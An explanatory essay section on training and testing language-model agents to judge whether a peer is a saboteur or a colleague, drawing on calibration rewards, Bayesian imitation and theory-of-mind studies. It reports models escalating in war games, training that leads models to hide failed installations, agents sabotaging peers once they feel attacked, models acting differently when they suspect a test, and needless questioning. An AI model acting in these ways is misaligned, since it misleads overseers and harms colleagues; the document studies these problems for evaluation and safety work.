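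The scoring is a bigger problem for conclusions about restraint. The side that chose the more severe option each turn generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner. A restrained player was therefore likely to lose to an aggressive one, whatever either of them believed. This is close to assuming the deterrence model, so GPT-5.2's losses can't show that restraint invites attack in a real crisis. Some scenarios also pushed the models towards violence. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation.

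Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide evidence about language models but very little about how human leaders would behave. They suspect that the models escalate partly because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Payne anticipates part of this objection, noting that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, so the Cold War setting can't have determined their choices. But the setting could still have made all of them more aggressive, and none of them made a concession in any of the 21 games.

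Payne also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines had different stories from those without. The win rates are unlikely to carry over, because there were so few games and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The failed forecasts are more useful as a warning about method, because restraint in games with no fixed end was poor evidence of what an opponent would do on its last turn, when it had nothing left to lose by attacking.

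## Training a model to stay uncertain about intent, and testing it

Agents often misjudge intent because they settle on an explanation too soon, and ordinary training encourages this in language models. Researchers have tried several ways of rewarding models for uncertainty instead, mostly with factual questions and cooperative users. None of the training methods below taught a model to tell a saboteur from a colleague, so using them for this involves some guesswork.

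### Why ordinary training rewards commitment

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that admitting uncertainty is never the best choice under this rule, because any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined used right-or-wrong grading.

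In the example of the five reversals, the evidence supported a 79% probability that a colleague had conflicting instructions and a 20% probability of sabotage. A model that answers "colleague" earns 0.79 points on average, whether it claims to be certain or mentions that sabotage is possible, while a model that says it can't tell earns nothing.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target *t* in the instructions and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

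*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so "colleague" would score 0.79 − 0.21 × 9 = −1.10 on average and "I don't know" would be better.

The penalty could be based on the harm a mistake would do. If a wrongful lockout is ten times as bad as needless patience, the agent needs to be at least 10/11 (about 91%) sure before locking someone out, which corresponds to a penalty of 10. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the task and the user, but the operator of a particular system could estimate it. They also leave hidden intent out of their analysis. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, their framework doesn't count an answer about cellphones as an error, because nothing in the question shows that it is wrong.

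People who grade a model's work can also reward commitment. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's outputs, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied cases where these people see only part of what the model did. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0, and the grader thinks a log without errors means success 60% of the time. The grader will then value a hidden failure at 6 and an openly reported one at 0, so training favors hiding failures.

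Lang and colleagues proved that under certain conditions this kind of training produces models that make their results look better than they are, waste effort making a good impression, or both. The proof assumes graders don't know how the model tends to behave. A grader who knew this exactly could allow for hidden failures, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

The same could happen with judgments of intent. A grader might read that an agent stopped a saboteur and see that the server now runs smoothly, but not see the instructions of the colleague the agent locked out. The grader could easily prefer that report to one from an agent that had waited and asked a question. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human feedback also tends to reward confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

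### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence *q*. Its reward was

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The part after the minus sign is the Brier score for that answer. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Reporting 100% confidence costs 0.30 on average, because the model loses a full point 30% of the time. Reporting 70% costs only

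0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by deliberately giving wrong answers and reporting 0% confidence. The *c* at the start of the reward prevents this. An honest report with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so answers more likely to be right earn more, and a deliberately wrong answer earns nothing. The logarithmic score would not work in place of the Brier score, because an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31, and the model would do better to be wrong on purpose.

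Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs for a third of the questions, both for another third, and neither for the rest, and added irrelevant paragraphs, so the model often had to answer without all the facts it needed. Calibration error in the table below is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

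| | Accuracy, same kind of questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and barely affected accuracy. A model with the same accuracy that always reported 62% confidence would also have been well calibrated. Its Brier score would have been about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model and 0.37 for the one trained on right-or-wrong rewards. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence overall, and only a little from lowering it more on doubtful answers. Friedman's two-minute warning to security officials also worked largely by lowering confidence overall.

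On the other six tests, a typical gap of 21 percentage points remained. The model also gave several contradictory answers such high probabilities that they added up to more than 100%, as the British analysts had done with the four tribes.

Telling a model to think about its uncertainty improved its calibration much less than changing its reward did. When Damani and colleagues asked the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip this analysis.

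An agent judging intent needs to give a probability for every explanation, not just the most likely one. If it reports only "colleague, 79%", nobody can tell whether the other 21% is for a saboteur or a harmless script, and a decision about a lockout depends on that.

### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

Inferring what users want from their choices is a more benign form of judging intent. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this task with simulated customers choosing flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the customer preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and a customer could have any of 624 sets of preferences. Most models hardly improved after the first round. According to Google Research's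 *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often assume that everybody wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues wrote a program that starts with equal probabilities for all 624 sets and updates them by Bayes' rule after every choice. They then trained two versions of each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One version learned to imitate the program's recommendations, and the other learned to recommend the flights that customers chose. The program often guessed wrong in the early rounds, when it had little evidence, but the models that imitated it still did better than those trained on the customers' choices. The models that imitated the program agreed with it about 80% of the time.

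A likely reason is that the program always makes the same recommendation from the same evidence. Two customers with different preferences can make the same first choice and then want different flights in the next round. A model trained on correct answers has to learn from both, although nothing it has seen could tell the customers apart. With enough examples it should still learn the right probabilities, but imitating the program teaches them more directly.

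The training also helped with tasks the models had not practiced, such as recommending hotels and real products from an online shop. When 500 people replaced the simulated customers, the trained models still improved from round to round, but every model was less accurate than with the simulated customers because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The original models did well with people after a single choice, since many people want predictable things such as a low price. An agent that knows what is common among its colleagues would have the same advantage.

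*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what these models had learned, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. The version trained to imitate the program made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers and about a third (chance level) for the original model. The imitating version's uncertainty also followed the program's more closely (a correlation of 0.61 against 0.30). Changing the order of the evidence had no significant effect on either trained version.

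Tsvilodub and colleagues also used probes to read the models' internal beliefs about the customer. The version trained on correct answers had less accurate beliefs and didn't make full use of them. Copying the other version's beliefs into it improved its recommendations, but they were still not as good as the other version's. A model can therefore fail because its beliefs are wrong or because it doesn't act on correct ones, and training has to address both problems.

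The customers in these experiments had fixed preferences, did not lie, and always fitted one of the 624 descriptions. A saboteur may choose its actions to look like a colleague, and its real goal may not be on any list of candidate goals. An exact Bayesian teacher also needs to know how likely each action is under each goal. If the other agents are language models, a developer could estimate this by running them many times with each set of instructions and counting what they do, though estimates for rare actions would require very many runs. Nobody in these studies tried this.

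### Keeping a list of possible intentions

A model can also keep track of several intentions without further training. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list three to five things a conversation partner might want and give each a probability. After every message, GPT-4o estimated how likely that message was given each intention, and the system updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, received the list and wrote the replies.

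The system measures its confidence as

1 − *H*/log *k*,

where *k* is the number of intentions and *H* is the entropy of the probabilities, which is larger when they are more evenly spread. Confidence is 0 when all the intentions are equally likely and 1 when one of them is certain. When confidence is low, the agent asks questions, and when it is high, the agent pursues its own goal.

For the five reversals, with probabilities of 20%, 79% and 1%, this measure is about 0.50. If the agent leaves the colleague off its list and puts sabotage at 95%, the measure rises to 0.71. The agent would then be less likely to ask a question in the case where the answer would help most.

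Xia and colleagues tested the system on 90 simulated social situations. Its average overall score was 3.45, compared with 3.13 for the small model alone and 3.38 for the small model when told the partner's true intention. One reason guessing the intention could score higher than knowing it is that the overall score includes credit for learning new information, and an agent that already knows what its partner wants has less reason to ask. The agent that knew the true intention did better than the system at achieving its own goals (7.62 against 7.32).

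The experiment is weak evidence that the probabilities themselves helped. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B and scored 3.76 when it wrote the replies itself, so any advice from it might have raised the score. GPT-4o also played the partner and graded the conversations. The results do not measure how accurate the listed probabilities were.

### Rewarding questions for what they lead to

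Someone who judges only the current reply will usually find a question less helpful than an answer. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) therefore had another language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns after each reply. They rewarded the reply based on how the task turned out, how much text the user had to deal with, and how engaging the conversation was.

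In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model's function also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained model first asked which method the user preferred. The original model's reply scored higher on a reward for immediate helpfulness, but the trained model's question scored higher on the reward based on the simulated future.

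Training Llama-3.1-8B this way raised its success rate on coding tasks from 9.3% to 13.0% and on mathematics from 11.0% to 16.5%, though both rates are still low. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and the work took 10.4% less time with the trained model.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the model asked at the right times, using questions about short texts that it had not trained on.

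| | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| After training | 52.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |

The trained model asked many more useful questions, but also many more needless ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common ambiguity is. If one question in ten is ambiguous, the trained model asks about 4 more useful questions and 16 more needless ones for every 100 it receives. This is worthwhile only if the benefit of a useful question is at least four and a half times the harm of a needless one. That could easily be true when a wrongful lockout is at stake, but it probably isn't for most everyday requests.

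The simulated users also answered in good faith. An agent trained only with such users might learn to trust whatever a suspect replies.

### A training procedure for judgments of intent

A developer could combine these methods to train a model on intent itself. The developer would write situations in which several agents share a system, then repeat the following steps many times.

1. Draw the hidden cause of the trouble at random. It might be a saboteur, a colleague with conflicting instructions, an old script, or something rarer, such as a tool that restores backups.
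2. Show the model only what one agent in that position would have seen.
3. Ask for the probability of each explanation, including "something else", with a total of 100%.
4. Let the model act. It can wait, suspend a peer's access, lock the peer out, or ask the peer or a human a question.
5. Show it what happens next and ask for its probabilities again.
6. Score both sets of probabilities against the true cause, and score the action by the harm it did, with a small charge for each question.

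| Part of the procedure | Closest trial | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions that the experimenter wrote | Anthropic's test with three migrating agents | Using such cases for training, with some real saboteurs |
| A restricted view | Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs | Removing another agent's instructions |
| A probability for each intention | Xia and colleagues, with prompts | Rewarding the model when the probabilities are accurate |
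| A choice between acting and asking | Wu and colleagues, with honest users | Partners who may lie |
| Separate scores for belief and action | Sobotka and colleagues, when testing models | Using both as rewards |

The combination is only a proposal, so it could fail even though versions of its parts have worked separately.

When there are several possible explanations, the Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each explanation's stated probability and its outcome (1 if it is true, 0 if not), so it runs from 0 to 2. Suppose that among training cases with the same visible evidence, 20% involve sabotage, 79% a colleague and 1% an automatic process.

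| Stated probabilities (sabotage, colleague, process) | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 20%, 79%, 1% | 0.34 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.42 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.67 |
| 95%, 0%, 5% | 1.52 |

The accurate answer does best, and a model that always gives equal probabilities does worse than one that is certain of the most likely explanation. The agent that overlooked the colleague does worst by far. This creates a strong incentive to consider the colleague, which Bayes' rule alone does not provide.

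The score needs to include the probabilities the model gives before it asks any questions. If only the final probabilities counted, the model could improve its score by asking about everything and would never learn to judge from limited evidence. The penalty for each question also has to be large enough that some questions aren't worth asking.

The share of training cases that include a saboteur affects how likely the model will think sabotage is. Suppose half of them include one, and the model sees evidence that is four times as likely with a saboteur as without. It will learn to estimate an 80% chance of sabotage, which is correct for those cases. If only 5% of such incidents outside training involve sabotage, the correct estimate from the same evidence is 17%. Developers could state the rate in each training case and vary it widely, so that the model has to use it. If they used only realistic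 rates, the model would see too few saboteurs to learn from.

Developers also need to define the true cause carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, agents with harmless instructions began to sabotage each other once they thought they were under attack. The model should therefore give separate probabilities for "Was this agent told to do harm?" and "Will it interfere in the next ten minutes?" Locking the other agent out can change whether it interferes, but not what it was told, because its instructions are fixed before the case begins. For the second question, developers should specify what the model is assumed to do during those ten minutes.

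### Side effects of the training

A model might learn to answer "I don't know" to everything. The Brier score discourages this, but a heavy penalty for wrong answers can encourage it. With a target of 90%, a model that always answers and is right 85% of the time scores −0.50 on average, while a model that never answers scores 0. Developers should include many cases with clear evidence and check that the model still answers them.

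Training for caution can also damage other abilities. In their mathematics experiments, Damani and colleagues gave examples of how to reason about uncertainty to one version of the model before its main training. This reduced its calibration error on other kinds of tests from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy on them fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect the model had forgotten some of what it knew.

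The choice of training partners could make the model more trusting or more suspicious in general. If every peer in training is innocent, as in Anthropic's experiment, a model can get a perfect score by never suspecting anyone. If most are hostile, it will do well by locking peers out early, and it may do the same to real colleagues. Practice against attackers could also teach it their methods, such as disguising hostile code. Developers should check for this regularly by placing the model among harmless peers, giving it full control of the system, and counting how often it attacks first.

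Including both kinds of partner doesn't solve the problem if hostile ones are easy to recognize. A model might learn that saboteurs write rude messages, for example, and then trust any polite attacker. Some hostile partners should therefore behave exactly like colleagues until late in the case, and some colleagues should look suspicious.

### Testing with matched cases

Anderson writes that current evaluations fail to measure what AI agents can do together or how they tend to behave, and mentions Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 as an exception. A test of judgments about intent needs groups of cases that differ in only one respect. The probabilities below come from the example of the five reversals.

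| What the tester changes | What the agent sees | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden cause | Exactly the same evidence | The same probabilities as before, with sabotage at 20% |
| One informative fact | The changes came openly from a colleague's account | Sabotage falls to less than 3% |
| One uninformative fact | A second record of a reversal it has already counted | No change |

In the first row, the agent can't tell whether it is facing a saboteur or a colleague, so it should give the same answer in both cases. If it is right more often than the evidence allows, the tester has probably left a clue by accident, such as a suspicious file name. The tester also knows the exact mixture of causes behind each set of evidence, and can therefore compare the agent's 95% directly with the correct 20%. Without this knowledge, the tester would need many cases to distinguish a bad estimate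 from bad luck.

The last two rows test how an agent changes its mind. Scoring only final answers could miss errors like those Llama-3.1-70B made in poker, because two errors may cancel out.

Testers should score each action twice, once using the agent's stated probabilities and once using the correct ones. Suppose an agent says sabotage is 95% likely and locks the peer out, when the correct probability is 20%. With the losses used earlier, locking the peer out is better than waiting at 95% but much worse at 20%, so this agent needs better beliefs. An agent that says 20% and still locks the peer out has the right belief but needs to learn to act on it.

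The results should also list false accusations and missed attacks separately. A model that trusts everyone would get 95% of cases right in a test with 5% saboteurs but miss every attack.

### Bets on what another agent will do next

Testers can ask a model to give probabilities for a peer's next moves and score them like any other forecast. This works even outside a test, where nobody may ever learn what the peer wanted, because its actions are still observable.

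This works only when the explanations predict different moves, so a bet on another reversal would show little. A better bet, taken from the earlier test for sabotage, is whether the peer will interfere again if the agent leaves the setting alone and gets the same result another way. A saboteur who expected this test could hold back, so one such bet can't prove that a peer is harmless.

### Predicting an agent and adapting to it

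A model may predict others well and still respond to them badly. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that most current theory-of-mind tests are broken and distinguish these two abilities. They call the ability to predict what another agent will do *literal theory of mind* and measure it by the difference between predicted and actual behavior. They call the ability to adapt to that agent *functional theory of mind* and measure it by *regret*, the points a player loses compared with the best possible response to its opponent.

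Several open models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player that chose at random would score on average 1 point less per round than one that played perfectly.

| | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
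| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 70B, for example, correctly predicted almost every time that its opponent would play rock, but played little better than chance. Random play is reasonable against an unknown opponent, because nobody can exploit it, but not against one that has played the same move fifty times. The version trained to follow instructions predicted slightly less well (92.1%) and played slightly better (a regret of 0.86), although a difference this small may be due to chance.

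These models are old, and newer ones are probably much better at such a simple game. Sobotka and colleagues also found a smaller gap between beliefs and moves in a newer commercial model. But the difference between beliefs and moves still matters for testing, because most benchmarks, including FANToM, only ask what others know or will do. An agent could answer these questions perfectly and still lock out a colleague it had correctly identified.

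Regret needs some adjustment before it can measure judgments of intent. Riemer and colleagues compare a player with one who already knows the opponent's strategy. An agent that has just found its work overwritten can't match that standard, however well it reasons, because it needs time to find out who is responsible. A fairer comparison would be with the best decision possible on the same evidence, like the program in the flight experiment.

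Riemer and colleagues also suggest a way to choose test cases. They calculate how much a player would lose by using the best response to one opponent against another. In their game, the loss is 1 point per round. If the best response, such as making a backup, is the same for a saboteur and a colleague, the case can't show whether the agent told them apart. Cases where confusing the two does a lot of harm are better tests.

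### New settings and recognized tests

A model that scores well on familiar cases may not do so on others. The model that Damani and colleagues trained had a calibration error seven times as high on unfamiliar tests as on familiar ones. Qiu and colleagues' models did better, but all their tasks involved inferring preferences from honest choices. A test of intent should therefore include whole settings and hidden causes that never appeared in training. For example, a model that has practiced only with shared files might be tested on a hospital calendar where a faulty clock causes the trouble. The right response may then be to give a high probability to "something else".

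The methods may also work differently in larger models. The models trained in these studies had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Qiu and colleagues left open whether their method would help larger ones or models that reason at length before they answer.

A model that recognizes a test could get a good score for the wrong reasons. If the colleague who looks suspicious in published tests usually turns out to be innocent, the model may learn to expect innocence and be unprepared for a real attacker. It might also behave more carefully when it thinks it is being graded. Models also mistake real situations for tests. In the incidents that Anthropic reviewed, Claude tended to misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and an agent that believes its environment isn't real has little reason to worry about locking out a colleague.

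Testers can look for such effects by running the same case with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names or unusually tidy logs. The probability the model assigns to sabotage should stay the same, since these details aren't evidence about the peer. Testers could also ask the model separately how likely it thinks a test is, though it may not answer honestly. Probes like those used by Tsvilodub and colleagues might show whether the model's internal beliefs match its answers, but they require access to its internal states, and training the probes requires cases where the truth is known.

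The most realistic test would use records from ordinary work. A developer could take incidents whose causes investigators established later, show the model only what the agent had seen at the time, and compare the model's probabilities with the findings. Such cases would be few and atypical, because people mostly investigate when something has gone badly wrong. Developers could reduce this bias by also investigating a random sample of incidents in which an agent suspected nobody.
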